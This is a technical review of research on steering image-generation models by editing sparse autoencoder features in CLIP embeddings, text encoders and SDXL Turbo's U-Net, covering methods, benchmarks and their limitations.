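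A reader asked how the subject transfer worked, and the published account does not give the procedure. In terms of the formulas for clamping, though, copying a set of features $S$ from photograph $B$ into photograph $A$ amounts to

$$h'=h_A+\sum_{i\in S}\left(z_i^B-z_i^A\right)d_i$$

If $S$ contains only the features for a dog, the edit should transfer the dog from $B$ but not the beach behind it. If $S$ contains every feature, the result is the SAE's reconstruction of $B$ plus the reconstruction error from $A$, so the edit nearly replaces $A$ with $B$.

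In the August study, fog grew less prominent as Daujotas lowered the activation of the fog features. Lowering the activation of animal features shrank the animal until it disappeared. Activation roughly measures how much of the picture a feature accounts for, and Daujotas used it when deciding which groups of features were worth showing to users.

Kandinsky generates a new picture from noise, guided by the edited vector, rather than altering the original photograph. Details that the vector does not record will therefore differ even if the experimenter changes nothing. A reader of the August study contrasted this with GANs, where one can find the input vector that reproduces a picture pixel for pixel, adjust it, and get the edited picture in a single pass. The reader thought the equivalents for diffusion models and SAEs were imprecise and computationally demanding.

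Much of the success of these edits probably comes from the CLIP embedding, not the SAE. *SMIC* (2024), a study of image compression, adds a multiple of a second photograph's CLIP vector to the first's and finds that the images' content also combines. As the multiple grows, the people in the second photograph become more prominent, until some of the first photograph's content is lost. Strong feature edits, or many combined, can be expected to fail in the same way. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that CLIP embeddings occupy only a restricted range of angles, so a large enough addition will turn the vector towards a region where the embeddings of real pictures don't occur.

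*StyleComposer* (2026) tests whether an edit to a picture's appearance moves its CLIP embedding in the same direction whatever the picture shows. It applies the same edits to five scenes and compares the average direction in each by cosine similarity. A value near one would mean that a single direction could serve for every scene. It concludes that the embedding mixes content with appearance, so the same edit moves the embedding differently in each scene. A feature has only one decoder direction, so it can at best approximate all of these movements. This may not spoil the picture, but an icon drawn on one template does not guarantee that the feature will have the same effect on other images.

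### One vector for the whole picture

Because the CLIP embedding is a single vector for the whole picture, raising a "fog" feature makes the entire scene foggy. A feature can still have a local effect if it represents something local, such as image borders, but the user cannot choose the location because it is part of the feature.

*RA-ClipScore* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate image generators, argues that CLIP-based scores have weaknesses because CLIP compresses each image into one global embedding, which limits what it can capture about particular regions. It also argues that CLIP's training makes descriptions compete, which strengthens an image's dominant attribute and suppresses others that are present. If so, the embedding may contain little information about a minor background object for any feature to detect.

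A related difficulty is attaching a property to the right object. DALL-E 2 did worse than GLIDE, a diffusion model conditioned on the text itself, on prompts for two cubes of different colours. When DALL-E 2's designers encoded such pictures with CLIP and regenerated them from the embeddings, the new pictures often mixed up which object had which colour. They suspected that the embedding does not explicitly record which property belongs to which object.

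*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP ignores which attributes belong to which objects when it compares an image with a text, but not when it compares two images or two texts. The image embedding may therefore contain these pairings in a form that the decoder does not use. Even so, turning up a general "red" feature does not specify which object should be red.

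An SAE trained inside the denoiser avoids the problem because the user can apply the feature to only one cube. The painting tool from Surkov and colleagues lets users do this.

### Later experiments with CLIP features

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) ran the closest successor to the icon experiment in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They used UnCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that generates images from the output of a CLIP image encoder, and trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on that encoder. They started from a blank white image instead of a template, set one feature to 50, left the others at their values for the white image, and generated an image from the result with UnCLIP.

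Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the human rater with DINOv2, a separate vision model, and used it to measure how similar each steered picture was to the 16 photographs that most activated the feature. This avoids the circularity of judging a CLIP edit with CLIP. The average similarity was 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1. They give no score for UnCLIP pictures steered in random directions, so it is hard to know how good 0.654 is.

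They found that only 11.88% of the features were both interpretable and steerable. This does not contradict Daujotas's 88%, because they counted a feature only if it scored above average on both measures, and many features must fall below average however good the SAE is. The interpretability score also depends on how well the feature matches a word from a fixed list of 1,197.

Of the features with above-average interpretability, 45% were also above average in steerability, compared with 58% of the rest. In this SAE, features with clear labels were no better for steering, and if anything worse. Browsing labels to choose a feature to clamp therefore does not favor the features that steer well.

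Kulkarni and colleagues also found that steering with SAE features often produced noisy images, whereas Daujotas reported images about as coherent as the originals. Differences in their methods could explain this. Kulkarni and colleagues used the value 50 for every feature, whatever its normal range, and they describe no step that restores the reconstruction error. To get cleaner images, they discarded the weakest features, kept 30,000, and trained additional units on concepts chosen in advance. The new units gave better images, but the average steering score rose only to 0.664.

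*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports a similarly low proportion without generating images. Its experiments set a feature to a high value throughout a layer of CLIP and measure how the model's probabilities change over a vocabulary of several thousand words. In one late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features examined (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of them shifted essentially all the probability to one word.

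The criterion explains most of the gap between 11% and 88%. A feature that spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words scores about $1/n$, and the threshold was 0.10. A feature that makes CLIP favour 40 breeds of dog equally would score 0.025 and fail, although its icon would clearly show a dog. So 11% of features single out a few words, while 88% have a visible effect.

It is less clear whether a feature keeps its effect in another generator. In the August study, Daujotas wrote that steering worked equally well in Stable Cascade, with slightly different best strengths, but gave no measurements. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Cascade* confirms that the model can produce variations of a picture from its CLIP embedding. However, in OpenVINO's conversion code, the model's image input takes 768 numbers, while Daujotas's vectors have 1,280. The pooled text input does take 1,280, and since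 CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, Daujotas may have used that input, but does not explain this in the post.

Kulkarni and colleagues offer some evidence that steering does not transfer easily between models. They compared 1,329 concepts that they could steer both in UnCLIP and in LLaVA, a chatbot that processes images with a CLIP encoder, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of steering scores. They infer that steerability depends largely on the model that uses the vector. This is a strict test of transfer, because the two systems use different CLIP models and LLaVA produces text instead of images. Two image generators given the same embedding would probably agree more.

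Other researchers have produced several of Daujotas's edits without an SAE. Dorfman, Cohen-Bar and colleagues (2025), in *IP-Composer*, worked with SDXL and IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets the model take a CLIP image embedding as input. To isolate a concept such as "outfit", they asked a language model for 150 descriptions of different outfits, embedded these with CLIP, and found the main directions in which the embeddings vary. With $P$ as the projection onto those directions, they replaced that part of a reference picture's embedding with the corresponding part of another picture's:

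$$e'=e_{\text{ref}}-P\,e_{\text{ref}}+P\,e_{\text{other}}$$

This method can place a subject in a scene, change the time of day, and transfer patterns, clothing or poses. In a user study, people usually preferred its results to those of the alternatives, including methods with special training. Unlike browsing a dictionary of SAE features, it lets the user name the concept, whether or not an SAE has learned it. However, it needs a second picture to supply the new content, whereas a single feature can be turned up on its own.

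Dorfman and colleagues also found that when they combined many concepts, or concepts that needed many directions, unwanted properties of the source pictures appeared in the result. They attribute this to the limited number of dimensions in the embedding. SAE features share the same dimensions, so Daujotas's stacks of hundreds of edits would need testing for the same problem before anyone relied on them.

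## Setting features in the text encoder

Experimenters can also edit features of the encoded prompt without changing the image network. An SAE trained on the prompt's word vectors learns features of language, so a "winter" feature reflects what the words mean rather than how snow looks on a particular roof.

An edit therefore applies either to the whole picture or to whatever the generator draws for one word. The user can't paint a mask to limit the edit to one region, because the text encoder has no image positions. The features also cover only what the text encoder represents. The encoding of "a dog in a park" is the same for every random seed, so it can't record which way the dog faces in one picture, or that the generator has added a bench. The edit takes little computation, though, and one SAE can work with every generator that uses the same text encoder. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5,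 for example, both use the T5 encoder.

### Adding or subtracting a phrase

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, let the user name the concept in words. They trained a TopK SAE, which they call a k-sparse autoencoder, on the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To steer, the software runs a phrase such as "winter" through the text encoder and the SAE, then adds the phrase's features to the prompt's activations:

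$$h'=h+\lambda\sum_i z_i^{C}\,d_i$$

Here $z_i^{C}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the phrase $C$. A positive $\lambda$ adds the concept and a negative one subtracts it. This is additive steering with many features at once, in proportions that the phrase determines. Kim and Ghadiyaram drop the TopK limit at this stage, so weakly active features also contribute. The sum covers the whole prompt rather than one chosen word.

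In their examples, the method turns a close-up of a dog into a full-body view, makes a car blue and strips the leaves from a tree. They did this in SDXL Turbo with SAEs trained on I2P, a collection of 4,703 user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They think the SAEs learned these harmless concepts because the prompts also contain phrases like "full shot" and "winter". High steering strengths sometimes changed other things, such as the style of a bench in the winter scene.

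### Removing nudity and gender stereotypes

The main test in Concept Steerers was removing nudity from images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and Ghadiyaram subtracted a phrase made up of words such as "naked" and "topless", then counted the images that a nudity detector still flagged. They used I2P and four sets of adversarial prompts, which are often nonsensical strings designed to get past safeguards. The table compares their method with three others that leave the model's weights unchanged. SAFREE filters toxic words out of the prompt, a negative prompt specifies what the guidance step should avoid, and TraSCE is a more elaborate form of negative prompting.

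| Method | Flagged, I2P | Flagged, average of adversarial sets | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.8% | 87.1% | 3.02 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27.0% | not reported |
| SAFREE | 1.45% | 33.5% | 4.24 |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.8% | 15.62 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.3% | 3.16 |

Kim and Ghadiyaram report a 20.01% improvement over SAFREE in removing unsafe concepts, averaged over the adversarial sets. By their own scores the gap is 29.2 percentage points, and they do not explain the difference. Their other headline claim, that the method is about five times faster than the previous best, uses a different baseline, TraSCE. The method is only 1.5 points better than TraSCE on safety, and it takes about a quarter less time than SAFREE. Its clearest advantage is that it does slightly better than TraSCE on safety while adding only 0.14 seconds per image.

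The adversarial results are better evidence than the I2P score, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the I2P prompts and used the I2P score to compare layers, dictionary sizes and strengths. They did not train it on the adversarial prompts. MACE, a method that retrains the model, did even better on those prompts, at 1.7%, but its images of ordinary scenes matched their captions less well.

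Steering did not noticeably reduce image quality. When 22 volunteers compared 50 harmless images with steered versions, they chose the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. Violence was harder to remove than nudity, and even with the SAE from the best layer, a detector flagged 43.7% of the images as violent. With SAEs from layers 4, 6 and 8, it flagged more than 80%, so the later layers seem to matter most for a concept this abstract.

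Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, subtract a gender association instead of a named concept. Their method, SAE Debias, averages the SAE features of men's and women's biographies separately in each of 28 professions, then subtracts the difference at the job word in the prompt. To test it, they generated ten pictures of "a person" in each of 83 jobs and calculated the share of the more common gender. Perfect balance would give 50%, but with only ten pictures per job, a generator equally likely to show either gender would average about 62%.

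The effect was small. The average share fell from 85.2% to 83.5% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a difference of 14 images out of 830. It fell further in SDXL, from 94.0% to 88.0%, but there the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, dropped from 13.8 to 10.3. The published formula may be part of the problem, because it subtracts the difference between the averages (male minus female) for every job, which pushes every picture towards women. That would worsen the imbalance for jobs that the generator already draws mostly as women.

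### A slider on one word

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) edit the vector of a single word, so that a user can make the woman in a picture laugh without affecting the man beside her. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on T5's final output for 12 million prompts, most of them captions of people.

To build a slider for happiness, they have a language model write 100 pairs of prompts such as "man on the beach" and "happy man on the beach". For each prompt, they record the highest activation that each feature reaches on any word. They divide the second prompt's values by the first's and keep the features with the largest ratios, since these probably carry the difference. This gives 100 short lists of feature values, and a singular value decomposition extracts the pattern that the lists most strongly share. With $s_i$ as the value of feature $i$ in that pattern, the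 edited word vector is

$$e'=b_{\text{pre}}+\sum_i\left(z_i+\omega s_i\right)d_i$$

The user moves the slider by changing $\omega$. Kamenetsky and colleagues write that $\omega=0$ recovers the original vector, but the formula leaves out the reconstruction error, so the picture could change slightly even when $\omega=0$.

The edit comes after the text encoder has finished, so the vectors of the other words don't change. Rewriting the prompt to say "a laughing woman" would change them, because T5 encodes each word in the context of the rest. The generator can still spread the edit's effect to other parts of the picture. In one example, an "angry" edit also altered the subject's hair colour, necklace and dress. Kamenetsky and colleagues prevented this by keeping the edit weak in the early denoising steps, which determine the layout, and strengthening it later.

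Kamenetsky and colleagues compared SAEdit with other ways of controlling the strength of an edit in FLUX, collecting 390 responses from users who saw pairs of results. Users preferred SAEdit to Concept Sliders, which trains a small add-on for each concept, 71% of the time, and to FluxSpace, which edits the generator's activations directly, 93% of the time. They also preferred it to Flux Kontext, a model that follows editing instructions, 70% of the time. Kontext has no built-in control for edit strength, so the researchers varied the guidance scale or the wording instead. All the test pictures were of people, and the edits changed attributes such as age, smiles and curly hair.

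Some edits fail by changing more than intended. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green also made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the SAE can't fully separate concepts that the generator has learned to associate.

### The same edits without an autoencoder

A simpler version of Concept Steerers would add the phrase's own activations to the prompt, with no SAE. The two methods are closely related. Writing $h_C$ for the phrase's activations and $\hat h_C$ for their reconstruction, the sum that Kim and Ghadiyaram add is

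$$\sum_i z_i^{C}\,d_i=h_C-b_{\text{pre}}-\left(h_C-\hat h_C\right)$$

Kim and Ghadiyaram's method is equivalent to using the phrase's activations minus both the SAE's baseline and its reconstruction error. They also tried adding the plain activations, subtracting only the baseline, and subtracting only the error. They found that all three versions left some nudity or damaged the picture, though they show only example images and give no scores. The SAE therefore filters the phrase's activations here, and the results do not show that any single feature represents nudity.

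Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, compared SAEdit with a dense direction in the same text encoder. For an age slider, they averaged the vectors of "old" and of "young" over 100 pairs of prompts and took the difference as the direction. A language model picked which words in the user's prompt to apply the direction to. They tested both methods on FLUX.1-dev. In the table, success is the rise in a vision-language model's score for the requested property, and change is the DreamSim distance from the original picture. DreamSim is similar in purpose to LPIPS.

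| Type of edit | Success, SAEdit | Success, dense direction | Change, SAEdit | Change, dense direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes (smile, age) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Whole scene (season, time of day) | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Style (cartoon, anime) | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All edits | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The dense direction made the requested change more fully in every category, but it also altered the picture more. For attributes and whole scenes, SAEdit achieved more of the requested change for the same amount of alteration, so it may have fallen short only because its edits were gentler. That doesn't explain why it barely worked on styles. SAEdit may have been at a disadvantage because its developers had published only examples of its prompt pairs, so Ekin and Gandelsman had to generate many of them themselves.

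Ekin and Gandelsman also measured the cosine similarity between the two methods' directions, which was 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime". T5's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so the two methods' directions are hardly more similar than random ones. They conclude that a concept can have several valid steering directions. This is plausible for "smile", since both methods handle attributes reasonably well, but SAEdit's direction for "anime" may just be poor.

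Which words the direction is added to matters as much as the direction itself. When Ekin and Gandelsman added their direction only to the prompt's first token (a word or piece of a word), success fell from 0.38 to 0.15. Adding it to every token raised success slightly, to 0.44, but increased the change from 0.20 to 0.34.

Moving a text encoding along any direction cannot make the generator draw something it is unable to draw. In one example, prompts for a five-fingered hand and a six-fingered hand both produced five fingers, so moving from one encoding to the other had no useful effect.

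### Single features and predefined concepts

The nearest equivalent to Daujotas's icons is an experiment in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* by Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025). They trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder and steered with one feature at a time, adding it to the prompt's encoding and steering the negative encoding used for guidance away from it.

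To find useful features, they ran the SAE on image captions and kept the features that were active on nouns, adjectives or adverbs, about 10% of the dictionary. They then generated four images with and without each feature and used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text as input, to name the difference. The names include "bird", "neon", "elderly" and the much vaguer "creative expression". They describe how a feature changes the image rather than when it is active, which is what names based on captions would describe.

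Olson and colleagues checked the feature names with CLIP on 100 combinations of prompt and feature. The original images had an average similarity of 0.264 to their prompts. Steering lowered this to 0.216, and adding the feature's name to the prompt text raised it to 0.228. The rise is statistically clear but recovers only a quarter of the loss, so steering seems to have changed the images in ways that the name doesn't describe. They don't report how well the original images match the extended prompts, which would show how much of the rise is due to steering. They found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer, which they attribute to its three text encoders, and many of its features had no clear meaning.

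In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) choose the concepts in advance, so they don't have to search for features. Their list for Stable Diffusion 3.5 includes hair colours, poses, places and objects such as a gun or a coffee cup. Each concept has its own block of ten numbers, which is zero for any prompt that doesn't mention the concept. A decoder turns the blocks into prompt embeddings. Training fits the decoder and the values in the blocks by reconstructing the embeddings of about 1,500 prompts. To remove a gun, the user sets its block to zero. To change brown hair to blond, the user sets the brown-hair block to zero and fills in the blond-hair block.

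El Harzli and colleagues inspected more than 50 images with edited hair, and the colour was right in all of them, including those with combinations left out of the training prompts, such as blond hair and blue eyes in a particular setting. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case, and report that edits sometimes also alter the rest of the image.

The design makes such side effects likely. It treats the embedding of the whole prompt, about 1.3 million numbers, as a single vector, so an edit to one concept can change the encoding of every word. A concept's ten numbers are also the same in every prompt, so they always decode to the same vector. Changing brown hair to blond adds the same difference whether the girl is on a horse or in a bar. El Harzli and colleagues suggest using larger blocks to separate concepts more finely, but a larger block would still decode to the same vector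 in every prompt.

An encoder could let the values vary with the prompt. El Harzli and colleagues described one but did not train it, so for now edits have to start from a prompt in the training set. Even with an encoder, a user could edit only the concepts on the list.

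## Setting features inside Stable Diffusion XL

Each activation vector inside the denoiser belongs to one cell of the picture, so a user can choose which feature to set and where in the picture to set it. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on these vectors in SDXL Turbo, the version of SDXL that can generate a picture in one step. They also built a benchmark, RIEBench, to compare SAE features with neurons and dense directions.

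### Four blocks out of eleven

SDXL's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched off one block at a time and compared the new picture with the original to find the most influential blocks. The four with the largest effect are around the middle of the network: down.2.1, the last transformer block in the shrinking half; mid.0, between the halves; and up.0.0 and up.0.1, the first two in the enlarging half.

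Over 20 prompts, switching off any one of these four transformer blocks changed the picture by an LPIPS of 0.35 to 0.52, while none of the other seven changed it by more than 0.28. The U-Net also has 17 residual blocks, which don't read the prompt, and four of them had a larger effect than any transformer block, up to 0.85. Three of those four are at the very start or end of the U-Net, where switching off a block may just wreck the picture, so a high score doesn't mean a block contains features worth steering. Surkov and colleagues suggest investigating the residual blocks next.

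A transformer block takes in the whole grid of vectors, computes an update from the grid and the prompt, and adds the update to the grid. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the update alone, which for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\Delta D_{ij}=D^{\text{out}}_{ij}-D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$$

The block's output $D^{\text{out}}$ also contains what earlier blocks added, so an SAE trained on it could not show which block was responsible for a feature.

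The training data came from running SDXL Turbo for one step on each of 1.5 million captions. At these four blocks, the grid has 16 by 16 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of a 512-pixel picture. Each cell has one update vector of 1,280 numbers, so the 1.5 million runs produced 384 million vectors per block.

Each block has its own SAE with 5,120 features. The first successful SAEs used $k = 10$, where $k$ is the number of features active at each cell. The best later ones use $k = 160$, and explained variance rose with every increase in $k$. The single-feature tests below use the earlier SAEs and RIEBench uses the later ones, so the two sets of results are about different features.

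Surkov and colleagues found no dead features after training, whereas nearly two thirds of the features in Daujotas's June dictionary were dead. They had about 75,000 training vectors per dictionary entry, compared with Daujotas's nine, although vectors from neighbouring cells of the same picture are far from independent. They also used Gao and colleagues' remedies for dead features.

To check the SAEs' reconstructions, they replaced each block's update with the reconstructed one. The table shows the results for the SAEs with $k=10$, alongside the effect of switching the block off.

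| Block | LPIPS, block switched off | Explained variance | LPIPS, update replaced by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.51 | 73.7% | 0.26 |
| mid.0 | 0.35 | 58.8% | 0.16 |
| up.0.0 | 0.40 | 64.2% | 0.16 |
| up.0.1 | 0.52 | 67.1% | 0.15 |

The SAE for down.2.1 explains the most variance, yet replacing that block's update with the SAE's reconstruction changes the picture most. Surkov and colleagues call the deviations minor, but for down.2.1 the change is about half as large as the one caused by switching the block off. If this block sets the layout, a small error could shift many objects slightly, which LPIPS would measure as differences all over the picture. Additive edits avoid this problem because they don't replace the update.

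### Painting with a feature

In the painting tool, SAEPaint, the user generates a picture, picks a feature and brushes over part of the picture. The tool then regenerates the picture, adding the feature only at the painted cells. It offers all four dictionaries, which contain 20,480 features in total. Surkov and colleagues recommend finding a useful feature by generating a picture that should contain the desired concept and checking which features are active there.

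Surkov and colleagues suggest that beginners try features such as "evil", "cartoon" and "image frame" from down.2.1, and "tiger stripes", "fur" and "twilight blur" from up.0.1. In one example, they painted the tiger feature onto a pirate's face, and in another onto a whole cat except its ears. They also made several edits in a row with up.0.1 features, changing the texture of one area after another while the rest of the picture stayed largely the same. They warn users that not all brushes mix well with all images.

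### Composition, detail and style

Surkov and colleagues propose that down.2.1 determines the composition, up.0.0 adds local details, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. They are much less sure about mid.0, and they call the whole account a preliminary hypothesis. Users of SDXL already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block. With SAEs, researchers can examine each block's contribution one feature at a time.

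In one case study, the researchers used a prompt for a film-style picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. For each block, they took the nine features with the highest average activation and turned each one up and down.

Several down.2.1 features matched phrases in the prompt, such as "professor sloth" and "wearing a tuxedo". Turning features down removed strings of lights, umbrellas or the people in the background, and in one case changed the type of suit. Some features were broader than the sloth picture suggested. One was active on the suit, but the images that activated it most showed masked characters in festive scenes, so a name based on the sloth picture alone would have been wrong.

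The up.0.1 features were hard to match to phrases, but many affected light, shadow or the texture of the sloth's hair. Turning a feature up often had the opposite effect to turning it down. One feature moved the colours between blue and orange, and another moved them between light and shadow. A texture feature in this block can apply to very different objects. The top images for one animal-print feature include an African wild dog, a woman's leopard-print top and a footstool.

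In up.0.0, the features covered small parts such as suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. Six of the nine features had the expected effect. Surkov and colleagues think these features often need relevant features in other blocks to work, so a collar feature presumably does little where there is no neck.

Features in mid.0 tended to correspond to positions, such as the lower right of a face, the left edge of the main object or the border of the image. Their activations were consistent from picture to picture, but turning them up or down had only subtle effects. SDXL Turbo's blocks receive no explicit information about where each cell is, but simple linear classifiers could predict a cell's position from the vectors entering each of the four blocks with more than 95% accuracy, so those vectors contain position information that features can represent.

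The feature icons that Surkov and colleagues made with an empty prompt also differ from block to block. Icons from down.2.1 showed recognizable things, those from up.0.1 looked like textures, and those from up.0.0 were abstract and hard to relate to the feature. The rest of the network still contributes to an icon. With the random seed the researchers used, the empty prompt alone gives a green and brown painting of nature. According to EPFL's project website, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the company Goodfire has since used the same kind of preview in its work on the painting tool Paint With Ember.

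They tested the role of up.0.1 with two measurements. The first was the CLIP similarity between each icon and the word "texture", which averaged 0.20 for up.0.1, 0.18 for up.0.0, 0.16 for down.2.1 and 0.14 for mid.0. Photographs of real textures scored only 0.18, lower than the icons from up.0.1, so the ranking of the blocks is more informative than the scores themselves.

The second measurement was how much colour varies within the regions where a feature is active. On a scale that runs to 765, the average distance from the feature's typical colour was 74 for up.0.1 and about 85 or 86 for the other three blocks. The lower figure for up.0.1 supports a modest link between that block and colour, which is reasonable because its features also include stripes and shadows.

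Edits to down.2.1 spread well beyond the region where a feature is active. Surkov and colleagues lowered its features by a strength of 10 and, in a table, reported an average change in pixel colour of 148 outside the active region and 116 inside it. For mid.0, the figures were 69 outside and 32 inside. Their text suggests that the table's inside and outside labels are swapped. Either way, restricting a composition feature to one area would probably not stop it from affecting the rest of the picture.

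### Tests of single features

The case studies cover only a few features, so Surkov and colleagues also tested a much larger sample. They measured whether a feature's top images have something in common, whether the feature causes what its label describes, and whether it is active when it should be.

For the first property, they sampled ten images from the 5% that most activate each feature and computed the average CLIP similarity between pairs.

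| What the images have in common | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random images) | 0.57 |
| A neuron in down.2.1 | 0.65 |
| An SAE feature in down.2.1 | 0.76 |
| A neuron in mid.0 | 0.67 |
| An SAE feature in mid.0 | 0.70 |
| The same prompt | 0.89 |

The features of up.0.0 and up.0.1 scored 0.74 and 0.73, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 for neurons. SAE features are therefore more specific than neurons in every block, though only slightly in mid.0. They also scored higher than principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, whose highest score was 0.66, in down.2.1. CLIP similarity works best for features that determine the subject of a picture. A feature for the lower right of a face could be perfectly specific even if its top images had low CLIP similarity.

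The causal test needed labels, so Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, OpenAI's vision-language model, describe each down.2.1 feature. They gave it five images in which the feature was inactive, four with increasing activation and the five with the highest activation. For the last nine, they also included copies with the areas of little or no activation faded out. They found the descriptions for the other three blocks unsatisfactory, which they attribute to the subtler effects of those features.

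They then compared the descriptions with the features' icons. The average CLIP similarity was 0.19, close to the 0.21 between the descriptions and the features' top images. Random images scored 0.12, and images generated directly from the descriptions scored 0.25. GPT-4o had not seen the icons, so this agreement is better evidence than a good match in Daujotas's study, where Gemini saw the icon before naming the feature. The result is only weak evidence about features in the other three blocks.

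For the last property, Surkov and colleagues found the 100 captions closest to each feature's description and generated a picture from each caption. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures and covered more than a tenth of the area in 40%. For random captions, the figures were 6% and 0.3%. A feature is far more likely to be active when its description fits the caption, but it is still inactive in two in five of those pictures. Some of these misses may come from an inaccurate description, from SDXL Turbo failing to draw what the caption described, or from gaps in the feature itself, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes.

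### From one step to twenty

Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs only on one-step generation, in which the denoiser goes from pure noise to a picture in a single step. In a longer process, most steps start from a partly finished picture, so the blocks receive different input. To test whether the SAEs still worked, they generated 100 pictures with SDXL Turbo in four steps and with the original SDXL over many steps, and found that the explained variance remained high at each step without further training.

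The active features settled quickly and then overlapped heavily from one step to the next for most of the process, as measured by the cosine similarity between feature activations at consecutive steps. A user can therefore steer the image by adding the same feature at many steps without its meaning changing.

The transfer to the original SDXL is less surprising than a transfer to an unrelated model would be, since SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL and has the same U-Net design. The evidence for steering is stronger for the four-step process, where RIEBench tests feature edits. Surkov and colleagues say that the edits also work well in the original SDXL over 20 steps, but the evidence for this consists of example pictures.

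### How RIEBench works

The name stands for "representation-based image editing benchmark". Each test uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". The aim is to move features from the generation of the pig into that of the bunny, so that the bunny picture changes towards the pig. A test goes as follows:

1. SDXL Turbo generates a picture from each prompt, starting from the same random noise.
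2. A segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, outlines the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other.
3. The software averages each feature's activation over the cells inside each outline and over the denoising steps.
4. It ranks the features of all four blocks together by how much more active they are in the pig than in the bunny, after adjusting for each block's total activation.
5. It generates a third picture from the bunny prompt, adding the features at the top of the ranking and subtracting those at the bottom.

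The software adds the same amount of a feature at every cell inside the mask, so it does not copy the pig's spatial pattern. In the paper's example, the result combines features of both animals.

The prompts come from PIEBench, an image-editing benchmark, and cover nine kinds of edit. Some edits need different masks. To add flowers to a woman's hair, the software uses the outline of the flowers in both generations, because the original picture has no flowers to outline. To delete a laptop from a table, it uses the laptop's outline in both. To change the style, it edits the whole grid.

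Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples of each kind and kept those in which both pictures showed what they should and the masks covered the right areas:

| Kind of edit | Examples kept |
|---|---|
| Change object | 36 |
| Add object | 27 |
| Delete object | 43 |
| Change content, such as a facial expression | 21 |
| Change pose | 20 |
| Change colour | 30 |
| Change material | 26 |
| Change background | 46 |
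| Change style | 47 |

About a third of the 450 examples dropped out. In the rest, rewriting the prompt already produces the requested content, so RIEBench cannot show whether features can do something that a prompt cannot. It mainly tests whether the features carry the difference between two images that the model can already generate.

For each edit, Surkov and colleagues vary the strength and the number of features. They then judge the results by their CLIP similarity to the edit prompt (here, the pig prompt) at a given LPIPS distance from the original picture.

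The experiment compares three methods. The first transfers 40 to 640 SAE features. The second transfers anywhere from 12,800 to all 204,800 of the neurons in the layers inside the same four blocks. The third, dense steering, adds the source picture's average update inside the mask and subtracts the target's, without using any features.

### What the benchmark shows

Surkov and colleagues at first reported that SAE features beat neurons and dense steering in every category except deletion. In the final version, from October 2025, they report no significant differences between the three methods in most categories. Neurons do best at changing objects when the edit is allowed to alter the picture more. SAE features and dense steering both do better than neurons at changing content, colour, material and style. RIEBench has only 20 to 47 examples per category, so tests on it could easily miss a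 small advantage.

Deleting an object often fails because the object moves. With the prompt "a lion in a suit sitting at a table with a laptop", subtracting the laptop's features at its original position tends to make the laptop reappear elsewhere on the table. This makes sense because the prompt still includes a laptop and the edit affects only the cells where the laptop first appeared. Surkov and colleagues suggest subtracting the features across the whole picture, or choosing them better.

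No method changes poses well. To change a dog from lying down to jumping, the generator has to put its legs and body in different cells, but the edit adds the same vector to every cell in the mask. That vector could represent "jumping" in general, but not where each leg should go.

The clearest advantage of SAE features is that an edit needs few of them. Even the smallest neuron edit uses 20 times as many units as the largest SAE edit. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAEs' advantage, because each block contains ten layers and a neuron contributes to only one of them, while an SAE feature describes part of the block's whole update. The largest SAE edit also uses 640 features, as many as the four SAEs together keep active at a single cell, so it is sparse only in comparison with the neuron edits. The edits with 40 or 80 features are better evidence that a few features can produce a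 visual change.

Surkov and colleagues call dense steering highly effective, even in the version that ranked it below SAE features. The formulas show why it should be hard to beat. Suppose the two masks coincide and the software transfers every SAE feature at a strength of 1. With bars for averages over the mask, $h$ for the block's update and $e$ for the SAE's reconstruction error, the total edit is

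$$\sum_i\left(\bar z_i^{\,\text{src}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{tgt}}\right)d_i=\left(\bar h^{\text{src}}-\bar h^{\text{tgt}}\right)-\left(\bar e^{\text{src}}-\bar e^{\text{tgt}}\right)$$

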